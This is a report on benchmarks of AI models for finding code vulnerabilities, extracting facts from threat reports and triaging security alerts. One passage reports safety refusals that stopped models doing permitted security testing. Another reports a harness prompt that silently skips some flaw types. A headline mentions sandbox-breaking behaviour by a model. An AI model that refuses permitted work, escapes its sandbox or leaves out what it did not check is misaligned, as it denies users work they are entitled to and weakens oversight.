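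In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek and colleagues set α = κp and β = κ(1 − p), so κ is the sum of α and β. A smaller κ then means that repeated scans resemble one another more closely. (Their text describes the effect the other way round, but the formula is clear.) If κ has the same meaning in both studies, the chance of missing a flaw in n scans is

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)

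For p = 0.5, α and β are both 3.4. The chance that five scans all miss the flaw is 3.4/6.8 × 4.4/7.8 × 5.4/8.8 × 6.4/9.8 × 7.4/10.8, or about 7.7%. Each miss makes it more likely that the flaw is hard for this model to find, so after four misses the chance of a fifth is 69% rather than 50%.

| Scans | Chance of missing the flaw if scans are independent | Chance with κ = 6.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
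| 2 | 25% | 28% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.8% |

Getting the chance of a miss below 1% takes seven independent scans but 13 correlated ones. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found similar excess variation outside security, in tests of mathematics and tool use. They warn that standard methods underestimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores.

The AISLE study also compared the cost of repeating one strong model with that of combining several cheap ones. The best model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 CVEs per scan. To have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more, a user would have to spend $41 on repeated scans with that model, or less than $1 on a mixture of cheap models.

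This comparison has two limitations. The researchers deliberately chose CVEs that models found only some of the time, which are the flaws that repeated scanning helps most. In *HoF-Bench*, which did not filter its CVEs this way, ten models scanned each CVE four times and together still missed 11 of the 95. The target also doesn't count false findings, so a mixture of models could meet it while producing a thousand of them. At $20 per review, as in the earlier triage example, reviewing two false findings would use up the $40 saving.

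In Snyk's data, one round of scans by all five configurations produced an average of 71 findings outside the reference set, and five rounds together produced 161. Over the same five rounds, the number of matched reference findings rose by no more than 14%. Some of the extra findings are real, so these counts don't measure precision, but somebody would have to check them all.

The same thing happens if a company runs its triage model several times and passes on an alert when any run flags it. With a 5% false-positive rate and five independent runs, at least one run would flag 23% of harmless alerts. The company with 10,000 alerts a day would get about 2,260 false findings instead of the 500 from a single run. Correlated runs would add fewer false findings, but they would also catch fewer of the attacks that a single run misses.

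Requiring several scans to agree has the opposite effect. Ignoring every finding that appeared only once would remove 80 of Snyk's 161 extra findings but keep the false one about `dbQuery()`. Developers would also miss real flaws that a model finds only occasionally. Variation can help in a search for vulnerabilities, as PentesterLab (2026) argues, provided somebody checks the results.

### Harmless changes to code and prompts

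Early models were easily misled by changes to a program's code that didn't affect what the program did. Using a set of tests called SecLLMHolmes, Ullah and colleagues found in 2023 that renaming functions or variables could make leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, give wrong answers in 26% of cases, and adding library functions could do so in 17%. Those models are now obsolete, but the method is still useful.

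A more recent experiment shows why average accuracy is a poor guide to consistency. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small models on code that describes computer chips. Adding unnecessary parentheses turned 22% of one model's correct answers into wrong ones, and 27% of the other's. Renaming things in the code raised the second model's overall accuracy by 9.8 percentage points, even though 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong, because it corrected a larger number of wrong answers. This wasn't a security task, and larger models may do better, but a security team could run the same kind of test on its own code.

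Vulnerability detectors may be sensitive to such changes because they rely partly on superficial features. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained only on standard measurements of source code, such as size and complexity, performed as well as the language models tested. When the researchers changed a measurement, the models' predictions tended to shift by a corresponding amount. Splitting a long function in two might therefore change a verdict without making the code any safer.

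Most changes to the prompt also change the task, so it is harder to assume they are harmless. Neef and colleagues found that telling a model which type of flaw to look for generally improved detection. Adding a longer role description and a four-step procedure made little difference overall, but it helped Qwen 3.5 and hurt OpenAI's Codex. Less specific prompts also tended to produce longer reports, and one report from Claude contained 48 findings. A team that rewrites its prompt should repeat its tests, even if the new wording seems equivalent.

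### Agreement between models

In November 2026, the security company Echo published a comparison of three much newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the models searched the same three open-source projects with the same harness and produced 446 findings. Echo removed duplicates, false positives, flaws an attacker could not reach and behaviour the projects had documented, which left 121 distinct issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

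A company that acted only when all three models agreed would therefore have ignored 120 of the 121 issues. The models' severity ratings also differed. GLM-5.3 rated one issue critical, Mythos rated it high, and GPT-5.6 Sol classified it as documented behaviour. Testing showed it was low severity. The models rated 45% of the issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after validation.

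The small overlap could mean that the models look for different things, or that each model finds flaws inconsistently. If each had the same 16% chance of finding any particular flaw, independently of the others, then of every 121 flaws that at least one model found, about 101 would come from a single model, 19 from two and one from all three. That is almost exactly the split in Echo's results. Three scans by one unreliable model could produce the same split, so a test has to run each model several times to separate the two explanations.

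In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings with Public Models*, by the security company Vidoc, Claude Opus 4.6 found a flaw in OpenBSD in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Both models found two other flaws in every run. At least some differences between models are therefore real, although three runs are very few.

How much models agree also depends on how much code they have to search. Simecek and colleagues told each model which files to examine, and 21 of the 95 CVEs were found by all ten models within four scans. With so much overlap, mixing models helped only a little. One scan by each of four leading models together found an average of 68 CVEs, compared with 65 for four scans by the best model.

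## How many vulnerabilities in code do models find, and how many reports are false?

In whole-project tests published in 2026, the best AI tools found roughly 60% to 80% of the known flaws. Between about 20% and 80% of their findings were false or matched no known flaw. The choice of model explains only part of that range. The amount of code, the rules in the harness and the scoring method can change a result just as much.

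### What a model has to work out

Many flaws let an attacker's data reach a dangerous operation. The point where the data enters is called the source, and the dangerous operation is called the sink. In Maria's shop, the source is the search box and the sink is the SQL command. In a larger shop, one file might read the search text, another might tidy up the spaces and a third might build the command. None of these files looks wrong by itself, so a tool has to follow the text through all of them. It also has to notice any step that makes the text harmless, such as a last file that sends the text separately from the command.

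Other flaws come from missing code. A page might show order 1001 to anyone who types that number into the address bar, because no code checks that the order belongs to them. Or a program might never release the memory it reserves, so the machine eventually runs out.

Models tend to recognise a dangerous pattern and overlook the check that makes it safe. *The state of AI for security*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, reports a test of this using samples of which half contain a flaw and half only look as if they do. When asked directly, 12 models missed no more than 5.2% of the flaws but flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe samples. When the prompt required proof of an attack, they flagged between 10% and 64% of the safe samples but missed 7% to 44% of the flaws. AWS discarded samples that models found easy, so ordinary code should produce fewer mistakes. The models also had to answer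 in a single call, without tools.

### VulnBench 2.0

The most detailed comparison of complete tools is VulnBench 2.0, published in October 2026. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine configurations on 20 open-source web applications with 108 known flaws, and checked each flaw with a working attack. In 62 of the flaws, the route from source to sink crosses files.

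The researchers all work for Snyk, and Snyk Code is again one of the tools tested. This time, however, they compiled the reference set themselves instead of taking it from Snyk Code. Some flaws were already in demonstration applications, and the researchers planted others with help from AI models.

A finding counts only if it gives the right type of flaw and locates both the source and the sink, each to within two lines. When a flaw has only one or two marked locations, matching one of them is enough. Each finding can count for only one flaw.

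| Configuration | Flaws found (of 108) | Findings | Findings that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk Code | 89 | 425 | 21% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, extra-high effort | 85 | 114 | 75% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5, medium effort, with Snyk Code's findings | 80 | 97 | 82% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5, extra-high effort | 73 | 98 | 74% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45 | 216 | 21% |
| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Terra | 35 | 221 | 16% |
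| Codex Security, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 | 267 | 13% |

Codex Security is OpenAI's vulnerability scanner. The Claude Code configurations used its built-in security review command. The remaining two configurations used the DeepSec scanner. The researchers scored DeepSec separately because it doesn't identify which location is the source and which is the sink.

Snyk Code's lead over Opus 5 could easily be due to chance. Snyk Code found 16 flaws that Opus 5 missed, and Opus 5 found 12 that Snyk Code missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time.

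Together they found 101 flaws, as many as all seven configurations in the table combined. Of the 12 that Opus 5 added, seven spanned more than one file, and three involved missing limits on what a user may see or change. Most of Snyk Code's 16 were within a single file. Six were open redirects, in which a link to a trusted site sends the visitor to an attacker's site.

Simply giving the model Snyk Code's findings did not produce the same benefit. At medium effort, Opus 5 found 80 flaws with the findings and 81 without them.

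Snyk Code's 21% precision understates its accuracy. Most of its unmatched findings concern types of flaw that the reference set doesn't cover, including 195 reports of passwords or keys written into the code. Some of these may be real problems. Among the types the set does cover, 69% of Snyk Code's findings matched, compared with 81% of Opus 5's.

The reference set also missed some flaws of the types it was meant to cover. The researchers reviewed 15 findings that several AI configurations had reported and Snyk Code had not, and judged 13 to be real. Seven were flaws of the covered types that Snyk Code had missed entirely, and the researchers reproduced all seven in the running applications. They didn't review findings that only one configuration reported, so there may be more missed flaws.

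These figures are somewhat uncertain, partly because each AI configuration scanned each application only once, and repeated scans often differ. The planted flaws could also favour either the AI models or Snyk Code. A model may more easily recognise flaws that a related model wrote, but some of the prompts used to plant them contained examples from a Snyk database, which may have helped Snyk Code. Nobody recorded which flaws came from which prompts.

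### What the harness leaves out

Opus 5 missed some flaws because of the instructions in Claude Code's security-review command. They tell the model not to report ReDoS, in which specially written text makes a pattern search run so long that the program stalls. They also tell it to report open redirects and prototype pollution, in which an attacker changes properties shared by many objects in a JavaScript program, only when extremely confident. These rules presumably exist to reduce false alarms.

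The test contains 20 flaws of these three types. Snyk Code found 18 and Opus 5 found nine. About a month later, Tal and colleagues ran Opus 5 again with a general prompt instead of the built-in command, and it found 16. On the 19 applications where this run finished, its total rose from 83 to 93 of 105 flaws, while precision fell slightly from 75% to 73%. The new prompt also cut the cost by more than a third and the time by almost half. This was a single run, but all seven results that changed for the three restricted types were improvements. A company using the built-in command might never learn that it skips a type of flaw the company cares about.

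DeepSec misses flaws at an earlier stage, when ordinary software selects the files for a model to examine. For 52 of the 108 flaws, the software selected none of the files involved, so even a perfect model could not have found them. It did much worse with Go and Python than with Java, where it selected at least one relevant file for all 12 flaws.

### Why one tool scored both 80 and 34

With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex Security found 34 flaws under the two-line rule, but it named the right type of flaw in the right file for 80. It often reported a location just above the dangerous operation. In one application, a function pastes text into a system command. The tool reported line 10, where the function begins, but the program runs the command on line 16.

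Allowing a ten-line error would raise the score from 34 to 71. The same change would add at most three flaws to any Claude Code result and none to Snyk Code's.

For a developer who reads the explanation and the surrounding function, 80 is probably closer to the number of useful warnings. It may be slightly too high, because a long file can contain two flaws of the same type and the warning may refer to the other one. The figure of 34 matters more if software uses the location, for example to insert a repair or to check whether a previously reported flaw is still there. A company choosing a scanner should therefore find out what counts as a matching location in a test. Opus 5 overtook Snyk Code under the two most lenient of the 20 alternative scoring rules the researchers tried.

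### Scanning costs and reviewing costs

Snyk Code scanned all 20 applications in eight minutes, while the AI configurations in the table took 2.4 to 8.9 hours. Model charges per flaw found ranged from $0.47 for Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Luna to $21.92 for Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol. In total, Sol cost 35 times as much as Luna and found 11 fewer flaws under the two-line rule. In Claude Code, Opus 5 cost about four times as much as Sonnet 5 and found 12 more. Snyk Code has no model charge, but the comparison excludes its licence fee.

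For most configurations, running the model costs little compared with having people review its findings. Running Opus 5 at extra-high effort on all 20 applications cost about $165. Checking its 114 findings would cost $2,280 at the $20 per review used earlier for alerts, and a code finding may well take longer to check than an alert.

The review work that Snyk Code adds depends on which of its findings the team reads. For the types of flaw in the reference set, Snyk Code reported 129 findings, 73 of which matched flaws that Opus 5 had found. That leaves at most 56 additional findings to check, 16 of which are known flaws. Reading everything else Snyk Code reported would add 296 reviews.

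### Larger projects

VulnBench's applications contain at most about 60,000 lines of code. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined much larger software, including parts of Linux. The study was first published in January 2026 and later updated with newer models.

The researchers measured the tools' recall on 265 known flaws of eight types in C, C++ and Java. They measured false findings by running the same tools on recent versions of 24 projects or parts of projects, some with millions of lines of code. The prompts specified the type of flaw to look for.

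The study compared static analysers with two kinds of AI tool. Codex and Claude Code are general programming agents, which can search a project and choose which files to open. Specialised detectors use a model for particular steps in a fixed procedure. IRIS, for example, uses a model to identify functions that might be sources or sinks, then uses the static analyser CodeQL to trace data between them.

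| Tool | Known flaws found | Findings in the 24 projects | Checked findings that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 192 of 265 (72%) | 131 | 79% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 165 of 265 (62%) | 44 | 20% |
| INFERROI, GPT-5.4 | 33 of 50 (66%) | 1,068 | 96% |
| IRIS, GPT-5.4 | 33 of 105 (31%) | 268 | 79% |
| LLMDFA, GPT-5.4 | 1 of 39 (3%) | 10 | 100% |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 2 of 110 (2%) | 453 | 95% |
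| KNighter, GPT-5.4 | 0 of 110 | 270 | 96% |
| CodeQL (no language model) | 37 of 265 (14%) | 6,874 | 85% |

The specialised detectors have smaller totals because they look for only some of the flaw types. The researchers ran them only on projects chosen for those types. The last column gives the false discovery rate, which is 100% minus precision.

Codex and RepoAudit got different results even though both used GPT-5.4. RepoAudit has a short built-in list of functions that reserve or release memory, but the projects often use their own. Claude Code and Codex had a milder version of this problem. In one Linux file with more than 17,000 lines, neither recognised that `nlmsg_new` reserves memory, so both missed that the program sometimes fails to release it.

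Li and colleagues then gave the tools a list of each project's memory functions. With the list, Codex found 45 of 50 memory leaks, up from 34, Claude Code found 48, up from 40, and CodeQL found 28, up from three. A company could write such a list for its own code, but it would need to know which functions to include.

Codex also judged whether the findings, including its own, were false. Two researchers reviewed 621 of these decisions and agreed with 94%, which reduces the concern about a conflict of interest. They sampled up to five real and five false findings per tool in each project, so the sample should have included most or all of Codex's own 44 findings.

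Claude Code cost $1.77 per finding and Codex cost $2.93. But so many of Claude Code's findings were false that it cost about $8.30 per real flaw, compared with about $3.70 for Codex. Counting the time people spend rejecting false findings would widen this gap. Although Codex cost less per real flaw, it found fewer of the known flaws.

These results seem to contradict VulnBench, where Claude Code had much higher precision than OpenAI's scanner. But the models, prompts, scoring rules and code were different, and Codex Security is a separate product from Codex. VulnBench's small applications contain an average of five known flaws each, many planted, whereas people have already searched projects such as Linux for flaws for years. When flaws are rarer, a larger share of findings will be false, as with alerts.

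### What causes false findings

Li and colleagues classified 5,896 false findings by their main cause. They read 355 reports themselves to work out the categories, then used Codex to classify the rest.

| Main cause | All tools | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistook harmless code for part of a flaw | 3,734 (63%) | 43 (42%) |
| Didn't follow the code into other functions or files | 861 (15%) | 20 (19%) |
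| Overlooked a check or other step that makes the code safe | 543 (9%) | 19 (18%) |
| Combined steps that can't happen together | 401 (7%) | 15 (15%) |
| Other | 357 (6%) | 6 (6%) |

An example of the most common mistake is treating an ordinary variable as a pointer to memory that might not exist. IRIS labelled `Map.put()`, a routine Java function that stores a value, as dangerous and reported data that reached it.

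Stopping the analysis too soon produces a different kind of error. Claude Code reported a memory leak in Linux because a function could fail and return without releasing some memory, but the function that called it releases the memory in that case. In the text editor Vim, a tool combined code for Windows with code for Haiku, another operating system, although no working copy of the program contains both.

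The 63% figure partly reflects which tools produced the most false findings. IRIS with the older GPT-4 produced 1,870 of the 5,896, and 88% of those came from mistaken program points. The two general agents together produced only 112. The researchers also checked for mistaken program points first, so a finding with several errors usually went into that category. For Claude Code, 52% of false findings came from the next three causes in the table, all of which involve misunderstanding how pieces of code work together.

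Static analysers make similar mistakes, and sometimes many of them have the same cause. CodeQL reported 6,345 possible flaws in the multimedia project GPAC, and 4,827 of them came from one coding habit. The developers omit a check when they know a function always returns a valid result, but CodeQL's rule flags every omission. A team could dismiss most of those reports together after investigating a few, whereas an AI tool's false findings may each need a separate explanation.

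### Single functions and running applications

Models struggle when they see only a fragment of the code, as an earlier test shows. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* (Walker, 2026), the security company ZeroPath tested Claude Opus 4.6 on individual C functions from real projects, using 435 functions with known flaws and the repaired version of each. Depending on the prompt, the model found between 25.1% and 28.5% of the flaws and reported at least one problem in 37% to 52% of the repaired functions.

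Some of those reports may be correct, because a repaired function can contain another flaw. But with the least demanding prompt, the model flagged only the repaired version in 27% of pairs, and repairs surely don't introduce new flaws that often. Asking for a detailed justification reduced the share of repaired functions flagged from 52% to 38% without lowering recall. Adding another agent to judge the findings raised recall by about one percentage point, but it raised that share to 43% and made the results vary more between runs.

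ZeroPath sells a system built around language models, so it benefits from the conclusion that a model alone isn't enough. The later tests of whole projects only partly support that conclusion, since general agents with ordinary search tools did far better than most of the specialised systems.

Sometimes a tester has no source code and can only send requests to a running application, as an outside attacker would. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* tests models this way on 100 private practice applications. Each attack has four steps, and a model solves an application only if it proves that it completed all four. In the results of 25 November 2026, Claude Opus 5 solved the most applications, 22, while Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21.

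Opus 5 solved 22% of the applications but completed 178 of the 400 steps, including 90 in applications that it didn't solve. The full test cost $923 with Opus 5 ($42 per application solved) and $33 with DeepSeek ($1.59 each).

BB Arena left 11 of its 31 configurations out of the ranking because safety refusals stopped them in more than ten applications. A company may therefore find that a capable model refuses the work. False findings earn no points because BB Arena requires proof, but the scores don't show how many false claims a model made. The site offers practice applications for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

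### The newest models

Nearly all these figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. VulnBench tested Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 in September 2026, and the other code tests used models of the same age or older. BB Arena updated its ranking after Anthropic released Fable and Mythos 5.2, but the ranking includes none of the three newer models.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested models on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3%, so Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer. The reported results don't include a false-positive rate, so they don't show how much work developers would have checking false reports. Some of the vulnerabilities may also have been in the models' training data, which could have raised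 the detection rates.

Fable 5.2 is the same model with stricter safeguards. When it blocks a high-risk security request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, so a team that tests Fable may be measuring a mixture of the two models.

OpenAI's newest models have quickly become better at cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The test doesn't measure recall or false findings in code, but it makes VulnBench's results for GPT-5.6 a poor guide to OpenAI's best current model. A stronger model would still miss flaws in files that the harness never gave it.

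### Flaws nobody has found

Recall in these tests covers only known flaws, which may be unusually easy, since somebody has already found or planted them.

Models also find new flaws. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities found by its models to 680 open-source projects, and it knew of 629 that had been fixed. Epoch AI, a research group, found that June 2026 had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs as any month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. Neither figure measures how many flaws the models missed.

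Logic flaws are especially hard to count because they may have no source or sink to mark in a reference set. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of four ways to look for such flaws. The test also found new ones in Linux and the Rust compiler.

Two tools can give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish by catching some, marking them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a later catch. If the tools find flaws independently, then

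total flaws ≈ (found by tool A × found by tool B) ÷ found by both

In VulnBench, Snyk Code found 89 flaws and Opus 5 found 85, including 73 that both found. The estimated total is 89 × 85 ÷ 73, or about 104, which is close to the 108 in the reference set. This method usually gives too low a number, because a flaw that is hard for one tool to find is often hard for the other. It also leaves out any type of flaw that neither tool can recognise.

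## Can models be trusted with threat reports and alerts?

Language models copy facts out of threat reports fairly well but are very bad at recalling those facts without the report. Their results with alerts range from nearly perfect to nearly useless, depending mainly on how much of the evidence they have to find themselves.

### Facts from a report and facts from memory

In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested three models on 350 threat reports about attacks between 2008 and 2020. The reports averaged 3,009 words, and the longest had 21,569. Several earlier studies found precision of 83% to 89%, but they gave the models single sentences or short paragraphs. A full report is harder because it often mentions other attackers, or methods that the same attackers used elsewhere.

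The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2. All three are now obsolete, so their exact scores matter less than the differences between tasks.

In the extraction task, a model read a report and listed the attacker group, the start date of its campaign, the CVE numbers of the flaws it exploited and how it got in, such as through an email with a malicious attachment. In the memory task, the model saw only the group's name and a short description, and had to supply details such as CVE numbers and the group's home country. The researchers compared the answers with a hand-checked reference set. The ranges below cover the three models, prompted without solved examples.

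| Fact | Precision, from a report | Recall, from a report | Precision, from memory | Recall, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE numbers | 67–72% | 87–90% | 10–21% | 6–17% |
| Ways in | 53–68% | 74–83% | 22–37% | 52–58% |
| Attacker group | 87–89% | 87–89% | Given | Given |
| Group and start date | 72–77% | 72–77% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Home country | Not tested | Not tested | 70–78% | 70–78% |

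The memory task is somewhat harder because it covers all of a group's campaigns rather than one. Even so, a team that asked one of these models to name the flaws a group exploits from memory would have got mostly wrong answers, while the same model found at least 87% of the flaws when given a report. Newer models may know more, but a company can avoid the problem by giving the model the report.

An ordinary text search can find every CVE number printed in a report, since they all start with "CVE-" and a year. Deciding which of them the attackers used in the campaign is harder, and about 30% of the numbers the models returned were wrong. A team could therefore use a text search to list the candidates and use the model only to choose among them. Checking the model's answers against that list would also catch any CVE number it had invented.

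Wrong dates accounted for about half of the errors about campaigns. GPT-4o named the right group for 87% of reports but got both the group and the start date right for only 72%.

Gemini and Mistral identified the type of attacker correctly only 2% of the time, though choosing at random among the reference set's three types (criminal, nation-state or spy) would give about 33%. A score so far below chance is more likely to come from a difference between the models' definitions and the reference set's than from ignorance, since a government's hackers who steal secrets could be either "nation-state" or "spy". Mezzi and colleagues, however, conclude that the models know almost nothing about attacker types. When the prompt included a few solved examples, Gemini's score rose to 54% and Mistral's to 36%.

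Newer systems can do better on a narrower task. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes one by Schwartz and colleagues that turns threat reports into draft detection rules for cloud services, with 92% precision and 98% recall. The log-search software accepts most of the drafts, but a rule it accepts can still miss the attack.

Extraction is also only part of an analyst's job. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues) divides threat research into deciding which reports matter, searching for more information and writing up the result. A model that extracts every fact correctly could still choose the wrong reports to read.

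### Severity scores and weakness types

Differences in definitions also complicate the rating of known vulnerabilities. The flaw in Maria's shop is CWE-89, SQL injection, but the catalogue also has a broader entry, CWE-943, for injection into any kind of data query. A test that accepts only exact matches would mark CWE-943 wrong, even though a model that gives that answer has identified the problem. NIST's analysts assume the worst when details are missing, so a model that assumes the mildest case will give lower severity scores than NIST even if it reads every record correctly.

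One small mistake by a model can change a vulnerability's severity rating. In version 3.1 of CVSS, the base score depends on eight choices, such as whether an attacker needs an account and how badly an attack would damage the data. A flaw scores 9.8 if anybody on the internet can easily exploit it, without an account or help from a user, and take complete control of the affected program. If a model wrongly decides that the attacker needs an ordinary user account, the score falls to 8.8. If the model instead wrongly decides that the attack is difficult to carry out, the score falls to 8.1. Either mistake changes the rating from critical to high.

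A model that made each of eight choices correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all eight right for only 66% of vulnerabilities. The average error can make such mistakes look harmless. If one score in five were wrong by a full point and the rest were exact, the average error would be 0.2 points. A company that sets repair deadlines by severity band should therefore count how often the band is wrong, and in which direction.

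### Ten repeats and a narrow interval

Mezzi and colleagues also tested consistency. They gave each model the same inputs ten times, at temperature zero and with the same seed (the starting number for any random choices), and calculated precision and recall each time. They then used bootstrapping, repeatedly drawing random samples from the ten scores, with repeats allowed, and averaging each sample. The interval containing the middle 90% of those averages was at most three percentage points wide for extraction and six for the memory task.

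An interval of zero width shows only that the total score stayed the same, though they treat it as perfect consistency. Suppose a model reads 100 reports twice. It gets reports 1 to 70 right the first time and reports 31 to 100 right the second time. It scores 70% both times, so the interval has zero width, but its result changed for 60 of the 100 reports. Qwen 3.5 had the same problem in the WordPress study.

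Even the overall score is less certain than the intervals suggest. With solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's recall for campaigns was 72% in the main test, but ten repeats gave an interval of 69% to 70%. That interval is for the average of the ten runs, so a single run can easily fall outside it.

It also leaves out the luck involved in choosing the reports. The researchers kept 30% of the reports, about 105, for testing models that had seen solved examples. With that many reports, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Repeating the test on the same reports doesn't reduce that margin.

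A team has to compare a model's answers report by report to find out whether the model is consistent. The published scores therefore neither confirm nor rule out the paper's example of a model that names one CVE to patch on the first try and a different one on the second.

### Confidence

A well-calibrated model would let a team accept confident answers and check the rest. Of the three models, only GPT-4o gave the researchers the probability of each token it wrote. They multiplied these probabilities for each answer and treated the product as the model's confidence.

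For campaigns, GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.25 and a Brier score of 0.26. A model that was 97% confident in every answer and right 72% of the time would get the same scores. GPT-4o's confidence may have varied somewhat, but the scores suggest that it did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. An automatic system that accepted every campaign above 90% confidence could have let through nearly all the mistakes.

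Including solved examples in the prompt didn't fix this. For CVE numbers, the calibration error rose from 0.28 to 0.35, even though the answers became more accurate.

### Fine-tuning helped with one fact and hurt the rest

Mezzi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the other 70% of the reports, about 245. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are high.

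| Fact | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group and start date | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Attacker group | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| CVE numbers | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Ways in | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

Training on 245 old reports improved only the models' answers about how attackers got in. The models had to choose these answers from a fixed list, so the training examples could teach them which description goes with which entry. Names, dates and CVE numbers differ from one report to the next, so learning them from old reports doesn't help much with a new one. It may even make a model more likely to repeat a familiar name instead of extracting the one in the text.

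Fine-tuning also raised Gemini's precision for CVE numbers from 69% to 81% but lowered its recall from 90% to 63%. That might suit a company that feeds the results straight into a block list. It would hurt an analyst who can quickly discard a wrong number but won't notice a missing one.

GPT-4o's figures may be unreliable because all its fine-tuned scores, for both extraction and memory, are identical to Mistral's. Somebody may have copied one model's results into the other's row. Gemini's scores don't have this problem and show the same pattern.

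Putting a few solved examples in the prompt worked better for CVE numbers, raising the F1 score by three to six points in all three models. It also avoided the large losses elsewhere.

### Five ways to investigate an alert

A threat report contains most of the facts that the model needs. An alert usually doesn't, so the model has to search for them. ALERT-BENCH, the test in which common designs dismissed 40% to 70% of attack alerts, measures this. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded logs through a SIEM and took a sample of 1,247 alerts. The model received one alert at a time and could search the logs before deciding whether to dismiss it. All five designs used GPT-4.1, and the published rates imply these counts:

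| Design | How it reaches a verdict | Attacks missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts flagged (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then answers | 91 | 1 |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each after reading the last result | 116 | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote | 122 | 3 |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own answer | 115 | 65 |
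| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its answer | 158 | 69 |

The simplest design missed the fewest attacks, raised only one false alarm, and used the fewest tokens, about 5,000 per alert. Chain-of-Verification used 33,000 tokens per alert, yet it missed the most attacks and raised the most false alarms.

Self-review introduced more mistakes than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 mistakes and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model found no new evidence and only reinterpreted what it already had.

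The five designs often missed different attacks, and 199 of the 225 (88%) were caught by at least one. However, a company that forwarded every alert flagged by any of the five would also forward 143 harmless alerts, or 14% of the harmless ones. If one alert in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.6% of the forwarded alerts would be attacks.

### When a search finds nothing

Many of the missed attacks followed searches that returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when all its searches came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned records. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

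An empty result may only mean that the model searched for the wrong thing. Suppose an attacker tries thousands of page addresses on the shop's website to see which ones exist. An alert about one of these requests names a page the attacker asked for only once, so searching for that page finds no other requests. Searching for the sender's network address would find thousands. In a later test, the researchers' own system missed an attack this way because it searched for a web address that appeared only once.

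Across all five designs, the models dismissed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so dismissing an alert because the searches found nothing was no safer than dismissing one at random.

Teams could easily overlook this problem, because the other 937 dismissals were correct.

When their searches found records, Direct-Prompt and ReAct caught similar shares of the attacks, 72% and 70%. ReAct's searches returned nothing more often, which accounts for much of the overall difference between the two. This suggests that empty searches contribute to wrong verdicts, although difficult alerts may instead cause both.

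### What AIDA changed

Tsegai and colleagues' own design, AIDA, divides the work into four roles. The Strategist, a language model, chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. The Executor, ordinary software, runs each search and records whether it returned results, returned nothing or failed. The Adversary, another call to the model, is given the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge, also a model call, makes the decision or requests more evidence, and applies the stricter standard for dismissals described earlier.

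In one case, an email account had seven logins in three minutes. The Strategist interpreted this as an automated attack. The Adversary pointed out that all the logins came from one address inside the company and none had failed, which is what happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

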